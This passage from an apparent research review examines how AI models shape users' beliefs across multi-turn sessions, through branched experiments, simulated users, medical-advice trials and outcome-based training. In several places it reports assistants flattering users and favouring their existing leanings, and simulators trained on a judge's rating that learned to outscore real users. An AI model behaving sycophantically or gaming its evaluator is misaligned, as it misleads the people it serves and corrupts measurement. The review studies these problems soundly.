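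These figures describe how people felt about their search. Nobody checked what they had come to believe, so the figures don't show that the first answer matters less than the last. The beekeeper, for example, would probably have said that she did very well in the pesticide session.

#### When measuring a belief changes it

To score the path, researchers need to know what a user believes after every turn, but asking her can change those beliefs. The belief-adjustment model predicts that a user who has to judge step by step will give more weight to the latest reply. *Intermediate Judgments Inhibit Belief Updating* reports instead that people who gave judgements along the way became less responsive to new evidence. Compared with ordinary use, the first effect would make an early error look less harmful, and the second would make it look more harmful.

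Repeated reports are also hard to interpret. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) analysed 7,200 trials in which people worked with an AI system and found that 67.3% of the reported changes in belief were exactly zero. On average people seemed to update too little, but when they did change their answer, they changed it by about the right amount (the slope was 0.95, where 1 would be a full update). Averaging all the reports would therefore make people look mildly cautious, though few of the individual reports fit that description. We also can't tell from a zero whether someone weighed the reply and rejected it or just left the slider where it was.

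Researchers could measure how asking participants about their beliefs affects the results by randomly assigning some to report a belief after every turn, some only before and after the session, and some only at the end. The last group is needed because even a question asked before the session may affect the results. In Yan's study, trainee teachers resisted bad advice better when they had answered before seeing it.

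### Branching a session

Sessions that begin with a wrong answer probably end worse than others, but this does not prove that the wrong answer is to blame. Assistants make more mistakes on hard questions, and users would have more trouble with those questions anyway. In a *branched session*, researchers continue the same session from two versions of one turn, so that only that turn differs at the start. A trial of first answers could run as follows:

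1. Researchers choose questions that have a known answer, which participants do not know but could find in the time available.
2. They write a correct and a wrong first reply to each question, equally long and equally confident, and assign each participant one of the two at random.
3. They put that reply into the assistant's context as if the assistant had written it. The participant and the assistant then continue freely.
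4. They score every participant's final belief and decision, including those of people who gave up or spotted the error.
5. They tell participants the right answer.

The difference between the groups is the total effect of the first answer, which acts through the user's judgement, her next questions and the assistant's reading of its own words. Leaving out the people who noticed the error would spoil the comparison, because those remaining in their group would be more trusting than the other group. Adjusting for how many questions people asked would also be a mistake, since the first answer may affect that number.

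To separate the routes, researchers could vary what the user reads independently of what the assistant's context contains. Some users would read that pesticide was to blame, while the assistant's context would say it had blamed mites. If those users still blamed pesticide at the end, the error must have persisted through them. This would be awkward to run, though, because the assistant might refer to a diagnosis the user had never seen.

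#### How many people it takes

Suppose that 60% of people reach the right answer after a correct first reply and 50% after a wrong one. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. This gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 385 people per group. To detect 55% against 50%, they would need about 1,560.

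Testing a remedy takes far more participants than measuring the harm. To detect that a warning halved the harm, from 10 points to 5, researchers would have to compare two differences rather than two success rates. They would need about 3,100 people in each of four groups, or more than 12,000 in all. A trial with one question would show the effect only for that question, so researchers should spread participants over many questions.

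#### The closest experiments so far

No published study appears to have run this experiment on open-ended research, although one may exist under another name. *Socioduality* (2026), a theoretical paper on human-AI interaction, lists tracing errors across turns as future work, including where an error first appeared and whether a correction lasted.

Some experiments use parts of this design. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot showed each person correct answers to three of the questions, chosen at random, and wrong answers to the other three. People could ask the chatbot more or look elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

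People relied on wrong answers even when they could consult other sources. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Consulting another AI system was associated with higher accuracy, but ordinary web search was not. People chose their own sources, so the second AI system may not have helped. The questions were short and unconnected, so a wrong answer to one could not misdirect a longer inquiry. Known answers can also go out of date. The correct answer to one question, the country with the most forest per person, changed from Suriname to Guyana between the experiment and the paper's publication.

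*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly gave 420 students an assistant that argued for the right answer on either all four opening questions or none of them. The assistant then argued against a correct answer that the student had given with great confidence (95% on average). This design can show how early errors affect later trust, but again each question was separate. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories, people stayed on one subject, but the researchers set the chatbot's side for the whole conversation, so the results do not isolate the effect of its first reply.

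### Why replaying old conversations is not enough

A cheaper method is to take recorded conversations, stop before each of the assistant's replies, and ask a new model to write that reply. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether models encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or claiming to have feelings. Each of 16 models wrote a reply at every turn of 229 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, which were two to five turns long. The models saw the conversation up to that point, including ChatGPT's earlier replies.

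The comparison between models is fair because every model answers the same messages. Longer conversations can also reveal problems that opening messages do not. Claude Opus 4.6 had the sixth-lowest rate of violations on opening messages, but ranked 14th of the 16 models in the longer conversations.

However, Huang, Zhu and colleagues state that the method does not measure how a model's own earlier replies change the conversation. A replay of the pesticide session gives no credit to a new model that would have asked for a mite count at turn 1, because the beekeeper's next message is still about pesticides. For the same reason, it does not penalize a model that would have misled her even more at turn 1.

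Researchers can still use a recorded session to test whether an early error affects a single later reply. They give a model two versions of the transcript, one with a correct first answer and one with a wrong one, and compare what it writes next. But the user's later messages are the same in both versions, so the test leaves out the user's part in carrying the error forward.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues also continued conversations for three more turns with a simulated user, starting from 90 opening messages and replies by three models. If the first reply had broken a given rule, the model broke it again in at least one later reply 82.4% of the time. If the first reply had followed the rule, the model broke it later 45.9% of the time. The first error may have led to the later ones, but some opening messages probably invite flattery at every turn, and some models flatter more than others, so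 the same gap could arise even if the first reply had no influence. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to give the same model the same opening message and randomly choose whether the first reply breaks the rule.

### Questions without an agreed answer

Suppose the beekeeper asks whether the government should ban a pesticide. She may learn facts that bear on the question, but there is no true answer to score her final view against. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a comparison with *deliberative polls*. Organisers of these polls survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again.

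Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls on subjects such as tax, energy and chatbots. They asked 4,088 people for their views before and after a conversation with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers then compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll.

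Views tended to move in the same direction as in the polls, both on US political issues (p = 0.02) and on policy for AI chatbots (p = 0.01). The travel group showed no significant association (p = 0.46 and 0.26). This suggests that discussing the issue made the difference, but the travel group was only a third as large, so a similar association would have been harder to detect there. Also, testing each group separately does not show that the groups differ.

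The AI conversations reproduced only some of the polls' results. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls but hardly changed after the AI conversations (+0.03). Opinions also became slightly more spread out, although the difference from the travel group was not significant (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason but did not test it.

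The six models had similar effects on people's views, but people rated the conversations very differently. They rated GPT-5 lower than other models on most questions about how accurate, compelling or enjoyable it was. User ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people come to think.

A benchmark like this can flag an assistant that moves people in the opposite direction to informed discussion, but it cannot show that either direction is right. The assistant might have better information than the poll's participants had, and another random sample of citizens might have moved differently. In *AI is changing our minds*, a later essay on the project, Kroner Dale and colleagues add that models could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. The benchmark also depends on recent polls, so the researchers left out subjects such as immigration, where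 the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

#### Counting the considerations on each side

Researchers can also examine what the assistant tells people. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) did this for 10,019 conversations about 30 decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 marked which of 201 considerations the chatbot had raised, and its ratings correlated strongly with those of human assistants. On average, 62% of the considerations favoured what the user had initially leaned towards. The share was above half for 28 of the 30 decisions.

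If users disagree on a question and the assistant consistently says more for each user's own side, that suggests sycophancy, because an assistant that ignored their leanings could not favour all of them. But an even split is not always a sign of quality, because one side may have much better arguments. Counting what the assistant said for each side also doesn't show how much weight users gave it.

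#### Changes of mind that a researcher can predict

The *martingale test* needs no true answer at all. It rests on a consequence of Bayes' rule: people who reason well cannot expect new evidence to move their belief in a particular direction, because if they could, they should already have moved. When the beekeeper first gave pesticide a 30% chance, she expected the assistant to name it with probability 0.34. That would take her to 79%. Otherwise she would fall to 0.03 / 0.66, or about 4.5%. Her average belief after the reply would be

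0.34 × 79.4% + 0.66 × 4.5% = 30%,

exactly where she began.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a measurement. They record a belief before and after a stretch of reasoning on many questions, and fit the line

change in belief = β₁ × starting belief + β₀ + error.

The slope β₁ is the score. If people who start at 70% rise to 74% on average and those who start at 30% fall to 26%, their changes differ by 8 points and their starting beliefs by 40, so the slope is 8/40, or 0.2. A positive slope means beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment, while a negative slope means they tend to move back.

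He and colleagues tested six models that have since been replaced, with no users involved. The models reasoned step by step about forecasts, disputed opinions and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 settings. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts and 0.10 for disputed opinions. On forecasts, slopes further from zero went with worse Brier scores, so the measure is somewhat related to accuracy. They say they did not establish this relationship for the paper reviews, where the decisions they used as the truth are themselves unreliable.

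With human users, a nonzero slope may not indicate a problem, because the test assumes that starting beliefs are calibrated. Suppose users give some statements a 60% chance of being true and others a 40% chance, but 80% of the first group and 20% of the second are true. An assistant that taught everyone the truth would raise average belief in the first group by 20 points and lower it in the second by 20. The slope would be 2, which looks like extreme entrenchment. If researchers asked only about true statements, the same assistant would produce a slope of −1, because the lowest starting beliefs would rise the most.

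Careless reporting distorts the slope as well. If a user happens to report 5 points too much at the start, her next report will tend to be lower even if her belief has not changed. Say that true starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and the random error in each report one of 5. A real slope of 0.06 would then show up as

(0.06 × 400 − 25) / (400 + 25) ≈ 0,

so the noise would hide an effect as large as those in the models. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applied the test to AI agents, addresses this problem of noise.

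A related test compares how far beliefs move with how much surer people become. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) explains that for a good reasoner the two should be equal on average, if movement is the squared change in belief and uncertainty is p(1 − p). For the beekeeper's first reply, the expected movement and the expected fall in uncertainty are both 0.126. If a user's belief swings from 30% to 79% and back, it has moved a lot, but the user is no surer than before. When this happens in many sessions, users are probably overreacting to single replies. The slope could miss this because swings up and down can cancel out. However, random error in the reports also adds movement, which can look like overreaction.

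Both tests can miss a sycophantic assistant because they check only whether beliefs change consistently. The users in Batista and Griffiths's proof pass both tests. Their average belief stays where it started, so the slope is zero and movement matches the fall in uncertainty. Counting considerations would reveal the problem, because users would mostly hear evidence for whichever cause they had named.

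## Trials with people and the use of simulated users

Several published trials have measured what people concluded after a session with an assistant, but none appears to have followed an early error through a whole inquiry. Many of these trials are about health, where doctors can agree on the right answers beforehand.

### A trial of medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine they had the symptoms described in a written scenario. In one scenario, a student suddenly gets a severe headache on a night out. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. Participants chose an action and named the conditions that had led them to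 it.

Three groups had to consult a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, and could ask it as many questions as they liked. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
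|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model named one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions per participant's answer (95% confidence interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people who used them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Participants chose the right action 43% of the time overall, and none of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time, so the gap between the models and their users was smaller on this measure.

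The trial ran from August to October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three models tested. Participants were also playing a role, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or judge the advice more carefully.

### Where the conversations broke down

The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, down from 95% when they had the full scenario. The larger drop came afterwards, when participants left the condition out of their answers so often that the figure fell below 35%. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were right. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were right, so they did little better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

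Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of these participants supplied more later. In two conversations, the model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

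Several participants mostly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could tell them. This resembles the beekeeper's session, where every question was about pesticide. Other participants steered the conversation away from the model's mistakes. But the trial did not vary the model's first answer, so it does not show how much of the harm began with that answer.

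Patients often do not know which details matter, and doctors learn to ask for them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical benchmarks skip this step by giving models a case that someone has already written up. It cites a classic study in which doctors used the referral letter and the patient's account to reach the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

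Professionals do not always benefit from using a model either. Bean and colleagues cite a 2024 trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues, in which access to a language model did not improve clinical reasoning. Bean and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors with a model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

### How well tests without people predicted the results

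Bean and colleagues found that the models' scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. They selected 236 questions on the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and the models mostly reached the pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

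A model's accuracy on the scenarios also did not show which model would help people most. Llama 3 was best at naming conditions when tested without a user. In conversation, Command R+ named a relevant condition most often, though the differences between models were within the margin of error. Yet people who used Command R+ listed the fewest relevant conditions.

The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. The model received a scenario and the same two questions, and consulted one of the three chatbots before answering. They ran each scenario ten times with each chatbot, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the results for people.

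Such an overestimate would matter less if simulated patients and real people had found the same scenarios difficult. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another at choosing the action, people did on average only 3.3 points better with GPT-4o, 3.1 with Llama 3 and 2.0 with Command R+. For naming conditions, there was no detectable relationship. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per chatbot, and a moderate relationship could have gone undetected.

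The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten chose the right action or none did.

### Newer assistants that ask questions first

An assistant that interviews the user could recover details the user would not think to mention. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SymptomAI* with 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms to one of five assistants. All five used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is newer than the models in the UK trial but also now out of date. A baseline assistant let the user lead, two others asked questions from medical training, and the remaining two chose their own questions.

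The researchers could check the assistants' answers for 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a clinician. They counted an assistant as correct if its five most likely diagnoses included the clinician's. The four interviewing assistants were on average 27.6% more accurate than the baseline, and each was significantly better. Assistants that asked standard medical questions were right 77.5% of the time, and those that chose their own questions were right 72.1% of the time, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

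One of the interviewing assistants gave a provisional list of diagnoses at every turn, while another waited until the end. Both beat the baseline, so early guesses do not seem to have ruined the final list. But Breda and colleagues scored only the assistants' lists, not what users believed. An interview may help the assistant find the right condition without helping the user to accept it, and most of the accuracy in the UK trial was lost between those two steps.

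In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked people preparing for a doctor's appointment whether they felt prepared after talking to a chatbot. Participants used either a plain chatbot or a structured one that asked about their situation, explained what to expect and suggested questions for the doctor. Both used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of those who used the structured chatbot, 73.8% felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain one.

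The researchers randomly assigned 5,960 people to an assistant but analysed conversations from only 802, mostly because the others never started. Users completed the survey after 460 of the 866 conversations. Everyone had an AI assistant, so the trial cannot show whether either assistant was better than none.

Doctors who reviewed some of the conversations also rated the structured assistant as more thorough, but their ratings did not correlate significantly with the users' own. How prepared a user feels is therefore a poor guide to how a doctor would judge the preparation.

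In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 45 written cases to 22 ChatGPT models, with no users involved, and found that newer models did not give better advice overall. The best model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. Current models are newer than all of these, and a new trial would be needed to find out whether they help people more.

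The way a user presents a case can also affect the advice they get. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, a health version of ChatGPT. When family or friends had played down the symptoms in borderline cases, its advice shifted significantly, mostly towards less urgent care.

### Trials in which people did better with AI

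Assistance has clearly improved people's answers in some trials. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices did better on biology tasks with language models than without them. They were also better calibrated, though still far too confident. When they reported 100% confidence, they scored about 45% on average, compared with about 35% for people without a model. Costello and colleagues found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months.

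In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) found a large immediate benefit in fact-checking. Althea is an AI system that retrieves evidence about a claim, such as a political rumour. Some participants explored the evidence step by step, choosing which kind to look at. Others got the system's verdict with a summary of the evidence, and a control group read unrelated news. The researchers later recruited a fourth group, who checked claims on their own with any tools they liked.

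About ten days later, participants judged claims without Althea. Some were claims from the first session, and others were new.

| Group | First session | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored evidence with Althea | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Got Althea's verdict | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Read unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |
| Searched by themselves | 73.2% | Not tested | 77.1% |

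With Althea, people judged about 84% of claims correctly in the first session, compared with 59% in the control group. After ten days, their advantage on the same claims was much smaller. On new claims, they did no better than people who had read unrelated news.

### Immediate success and later ability

The researchers randomly assigned people to the three groups in the first part of the Althea study, so the groups were comparable. Their results are good evidence that one session with Althea did not teach people to check claims unaided. That kind of ability would let the beekeeper find out why a colony died next winter. Churina and colleagues also describe a smaller study by Rani and colleagues, in which 67 people completed all three stages. Talking with an AI about news immediately made people more accurate, but their unaided accuracy had fallen significantly four weeks later.

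The evidence that people learn more by searching on their own is weaker. People were not randomly assigned to the self-search group, and only 45.8% of its members returned for the second session, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups. Those who stayed may have been better at the task or more interested in it. However, the whole group's average would fall to about 60% only if the people who left had averaged about 46% on the new claims. The self-search group also stayed ahead when Churina and colleagues applied a worst-case adjustment for dropout.

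The self-search group worked without Althea in both sessions, while the Althea users practised with it and then lost it for the second session. A further group that kept Althea in the second session would show how much of the decline came from losing the tool. People also liked working alone less. The self-search group rated the second session 3.5 out of 5, while every other session got at least 4.4.

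In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined whether assistants step in before a learner has had time to think. They used a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the student and had it try 1,500 mathematics problems, programming problems and brain teasers. Four other models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, received the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once with advice.

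The assistants interrupted in 90% of cases, after seeing 18% of the reasoning on average. Their advice turned 25.5% of answers from wrong to right and 5.4% from right to wrong. On related new problems, though, students who could see the earlier problem and the advice did no better than students who saw neither. The average difference ranged from −4 to +4 percentage points, depending on the subject.

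Fifty people took the assistant's role on 30 of the brain teasers. Some saw the reasoning appear gradually, and they interrupted 74% of the time, after 74% of the reasoning had appeared. The models interrupted 94% of the time, after 24% of the reasoning had appeared. The models gave away the full solution in 14.2% of their interruptions, compared with 5.4% for people.

This is good evidence that the models tended to interrupt early, but weak evidence that interrupting early prevents learning. The simulated students also did not improve on new problems when they could see their own earlier attempt without any advice, so they may have been poor at learning from examples. Teo and colleagues acknowledge that simulated students may not reproduce how people learn.

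### Why researchers simulate users

Cost is one reason to replace people with models. Bean and colleagues paid participants only £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in all. But testing whether a warning halves the harm of a wrong first answer could take more than 12,000 participants, as calculated earlier, and developers may want to compare dozens of versions of an assistant. Trials with people can also be slow. The UK trial finished collecting data in October 2024 and appeared in a journal in February 2026. Records of real conversations are hard to use instead, because privacy rules limit their use and, as Duan, Huang and Wei (2026) note in *LifeSim*, public logs that cover several years are extremely scarce.

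Simulated users also make it easy to repeat an experiment. A person can read a first answer only once, so researchers testing two versions of that answer have to compare different people. With a simulated beekeeper, they can branch one session and run both versions. Laban and Hayashi similarly used a simulated user to reveal the same instruction either all at once or in pieces.

Researchers also know the truth about a simulated case because they write it. For example, they can decide that mites killed the bees and choose what the beekeeper knows at the start. After each turn, they can copy the conversation, ask the simulated beekeeper in the copy how likely it is that mites killed the bees, and then continue the original. Asking real people about their beliefs may change those beliefs, but a question asked in the copy doesn't affect the original conversation. The beekeeper's estimate is only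 useful if a real person's belief would have changed in much the same way.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

Language models that play users tend to be too helpful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared them with people on customer service tasks. The simulated customers were wordy and uniformly polite. They gave all the relevant information at the start and cooperated when the assistant made mistakes. Assistants completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

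Some differences between simulated users and people don't make the assistant's job easier. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its turns when playing a customer, twice as often as people did. A simulated beekeeper with the same habit might doubt the pesticide diagnosis more than a real beekeeper would, and the test would then understate the harm done when the assistant is confidently wrong.

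*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. The simulators missed some common behaviours and showed others that real users did not. Combining two simulators with different strengths can cover more of the range of real behaviour. The gap also matters for training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) examines how the choice of simulator affects the assistant trained with it.

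### Comparing changes of belief turn by turn

A simulated user whose writing differs from a person's might still change its mind as a person would. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. People discussed a disputed claim with GPT-5, for example that social media make people stupid, and GPT-5 argued against the side they leaned towards. In most of the text conversations, participants rated their agreement with the claim from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of GPT-5's messages and at the end.

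The 84 people fell into two groups. Forty-four hardly moved, ending an average of 4 points closer to GPT-5's side. The other 40 ended an average of 44 points closer, typically moving a long way early on and then part of the way back. A simulator that moved everyone by the overall average of about 23 points would get the mean right but resemble neither group.

The researchers compared people with three kinds of simulated user. One was a language model with ordinary instructions to play the part. Another also got a description of how the user's beliefs depended on one another. The last used a *Bayesian network*, a set of linked probabilities for the claim and a few related beliefs. It worked in three steps:

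1. A language model splits the persuader's message into separate arguments and marks which beliefs each one bears on.
2. The program raises or lowers those probabilities, by an amount that depends on the argument's relevance and on which style of argument this user responds to.
3. A language model writes the user's reply from the updated beliefs.

GPT-5.4 then rated how human each conversation and its changes of belief looked, from 0 to 100. Real people averaged 80.0, the Bayesian network 81.3 and the two simpler simulators about 64.

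#### Arguments and mere repetition

Moore and colleagues also had a crude persuader repeat that the claim was true, or that it was false, without giving reasons. This repetition moved the two simpler simulators 8 and 10 points more, on average, than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, GPT-5's arguments moved the simulated user by less than 1 point, and repetition moved it by 89. The Bayesian network moved 7 points less in response to repetition than to arguments.

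This would be a serious fault in a simulated beekeeper, because an assistant could appear to teach her something just by repeating it. The choice of simulator also changed how the persuaders ranked. The crude one came first or second of six with the simpler simulators, and last with the Bayesian network.

However, this comparison used only simulated users, so it does not show how much people's views would have shifted. Churina and colleagues note that other research has found that repetition alone makes claims seem more accurate. A simulator that ignored repetition could therefore also be wrong.

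A comparison with individual people showed much smaller differences between the simulators. Moore and colleagues started each simulator with a real participant's beliefs and compared the result with the beliefs of another person with similar starting beliefs. The average error was 14.3 points for the Bayesian network and about 14.5 for the other two. Predicting one real person's answers from another's gave an error of 15.1. The test covered only one claim, and they treat the result as a pilot. It suggests that a simulator can look much more human to a judge without being much better at predicting what people will believe.

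The claims in this study were mostly matters of opinion, so its results do not show whether simulated users would reach the correct answer, or keep a mistaken belief, as often as people do.

### Training simulators to pass for people

Developers can also train a simulator to write more like real users. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, based their method on the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. They used real chats and discussions from the forum site Reddit. For each message, a language model saw what the user had really written and what the simulator had produced. It gave a score s from 1, if the real message looked more human, to 7, if the simulator's did. The reward was

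(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

Scores above 5 earned no extra reward. In early experiments without this limit, simulators learned to produce messages that the judge rated as more human than messages from real users.

The researchers then asked 360 people to pick the real user's message from each pair. For chats, people mistook the simulator's message for the real one 57% of the time, with a margin of error of 5 points. A simulator trained to match the content of the real message reached 50%. On Reddit discussions, the two simulators did about equally well.

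Without this training, larger models were not much more convincing as users than smaller ones. The model that judged the messages rated GPT-5 only slightly better at playing a user than an 8-billion-parameter model that also lacked the training. GPT-5's messages were often long and cautious, like an assistant's.

Wang and colleagues tested whether each message sounded like a particular person, but not whether the simulated user would come to believe what that person would. Their test would not penalise a simulated beekeeper that wrote short, impatient messages with convincing typing mistakes but recognised straight away that the pesticide diagnosis was wrong, when a real beekeeper might have believed it.

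### Which human weaknesses a simulator needs

To measure the effect of an early error, a simulator has to make the mistakes that keep people from correcting it. Researchers could check whether it does by running it through experiments that human participants have already completed.

A simulated user should show anchoring. Yan's trainee teachers did worse when they read misleading advice before judging a case than when they judged the case before reading the advice, and simulated trainees should show a gap of similar size. Ordinary language models may not, since the ones Hämäläinen tested mostly did not show the order effect that Asch found in people.

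A simulated user should also ask narrower questions when a person with the same beliefs would. The people in Sharma and colleagues' study did this most when the chatbot agreed with them. In the beekeeper's case, a simulator that always asks for both sides would ask about mites, and so correct an inquiry that a real beekeeper might get wrong.

People's failure to notice errors may be the hardest behavior to simulate, because the model playing the beekeeper was trained on text about mites. Developers can instruct it to act as if it knew nothing about them, but that training may still affect which answers it challenges. This could be one reason the simulated patients in the UK trial did so much better than people. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, people were only slightly better than chance at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones, and a simulated user should do about as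 badly.

A simulator that notices too many errors can make the worse assistant look better. Suppose assistant A names a cause immediately and is right in 80% of sessions. Assistant B asks for a mite count first and is right in 90%, but 5% of users give up when it asks and never find the cause. Users who notice a wrong answer go on to find the right one, and the rest keep the error. If users notice a share n of the errors, the share who end up right is

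A: 0.80 + 0.20n

B: 0.95 × (0.90 + 0.10n).

| Errors that users notice | A: users who end up right | B: users who end up right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 93% |
| 20% | 84% | 87% |

If simulated users notice 80% of errors and people notice 20%, assistant A ranks higher in the simulation, but people would do better with assistant B. The ranking changes when users notice about 52% of errors. A simulator therefore needs to predict the difference between two assistants, and developers can check whether it does only by testing at least some pairs of assistants with people as well.

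## Training assistants on the outcome of a session

Developers can use the score of a simulated session to train an assistant as well as to compare assistants. They would reward replies that lead to a good epistemic outcome, even if a rater would have preferred a different reply at the time. But each session produces only one score, after the last turn, so it is hard to tell which replies contributed to it. Researchers call this problem *credit assignment*.

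### One score for many turns

A common method is to run several sessions from the same opening message and give every reply in a session the same credit, which is that session's score minus the group's average. Suppose the assistant goes through the beekeeper's inquiry four times. She ends up right about the cause in three sessions, which score 1, and wrong in the fourth, which scores 0. The average is 0.75, so every reply in the three successful sessions gets +0.25 and every reply in the failed one gets −0.75. If the failed session is the one about pesticide, training makes both the wrong diagnosis and the four correct replies less likely.

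Such mistakes tend to cancel out, because correct replies about pesticides also occur in sessions that end well. But this can take hundreds of sessions, just as a trial needs hundreds of people to detect a modest difference. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes another fault, which more sessions do not remove. A score for the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as an answer based on evidence. An assistant that guessed mites correctly without asking anything would earn the same +0.25 as one that had asked for a mite count.

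### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, judge a reply by where it leads. A simulated user continues the conversation from that reply several times, and the reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations. The score of a conversation is

task score − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity.

The task score compares the final product with a known solution. Length is the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets its weight. Another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The simulation covers only the next few turns to save computation, and two turns gave a good balance between benefit and computation.

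In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply contains a full program, which also removes punctuation and common words without asking. Another reply asks what the user needs. A model that rated each reply's immediate helpfulness scored the program higher. Both replies got a task score of zero, because the program was wrong and the question contained no program. When later turns were simulated, the question got a much higher reward because it led to a correct program.

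Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. Newer models have since replaced both. The table compares one trained version with the original model, with and without instructions to ask questions.

| Task | Original model | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (similarity to a target text, out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
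| Code (programs that pass the tests) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths (correct answers) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the instructed model, but the gains on code and maths were only 2 and 4 percentage points.

CollabLLM also learned to ask for clarification more often in general. On a separate set of questions, it did so for 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also did so for 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

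Wu and colleagues then tested the models with 201 people, who wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement over at least eight turns. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and its users took 10.4% less time than users of the original model. Of CollabLLM's users, 56.9% rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39.3% for the original model. One user complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and a CollabLLM user complained of having to repeat information.

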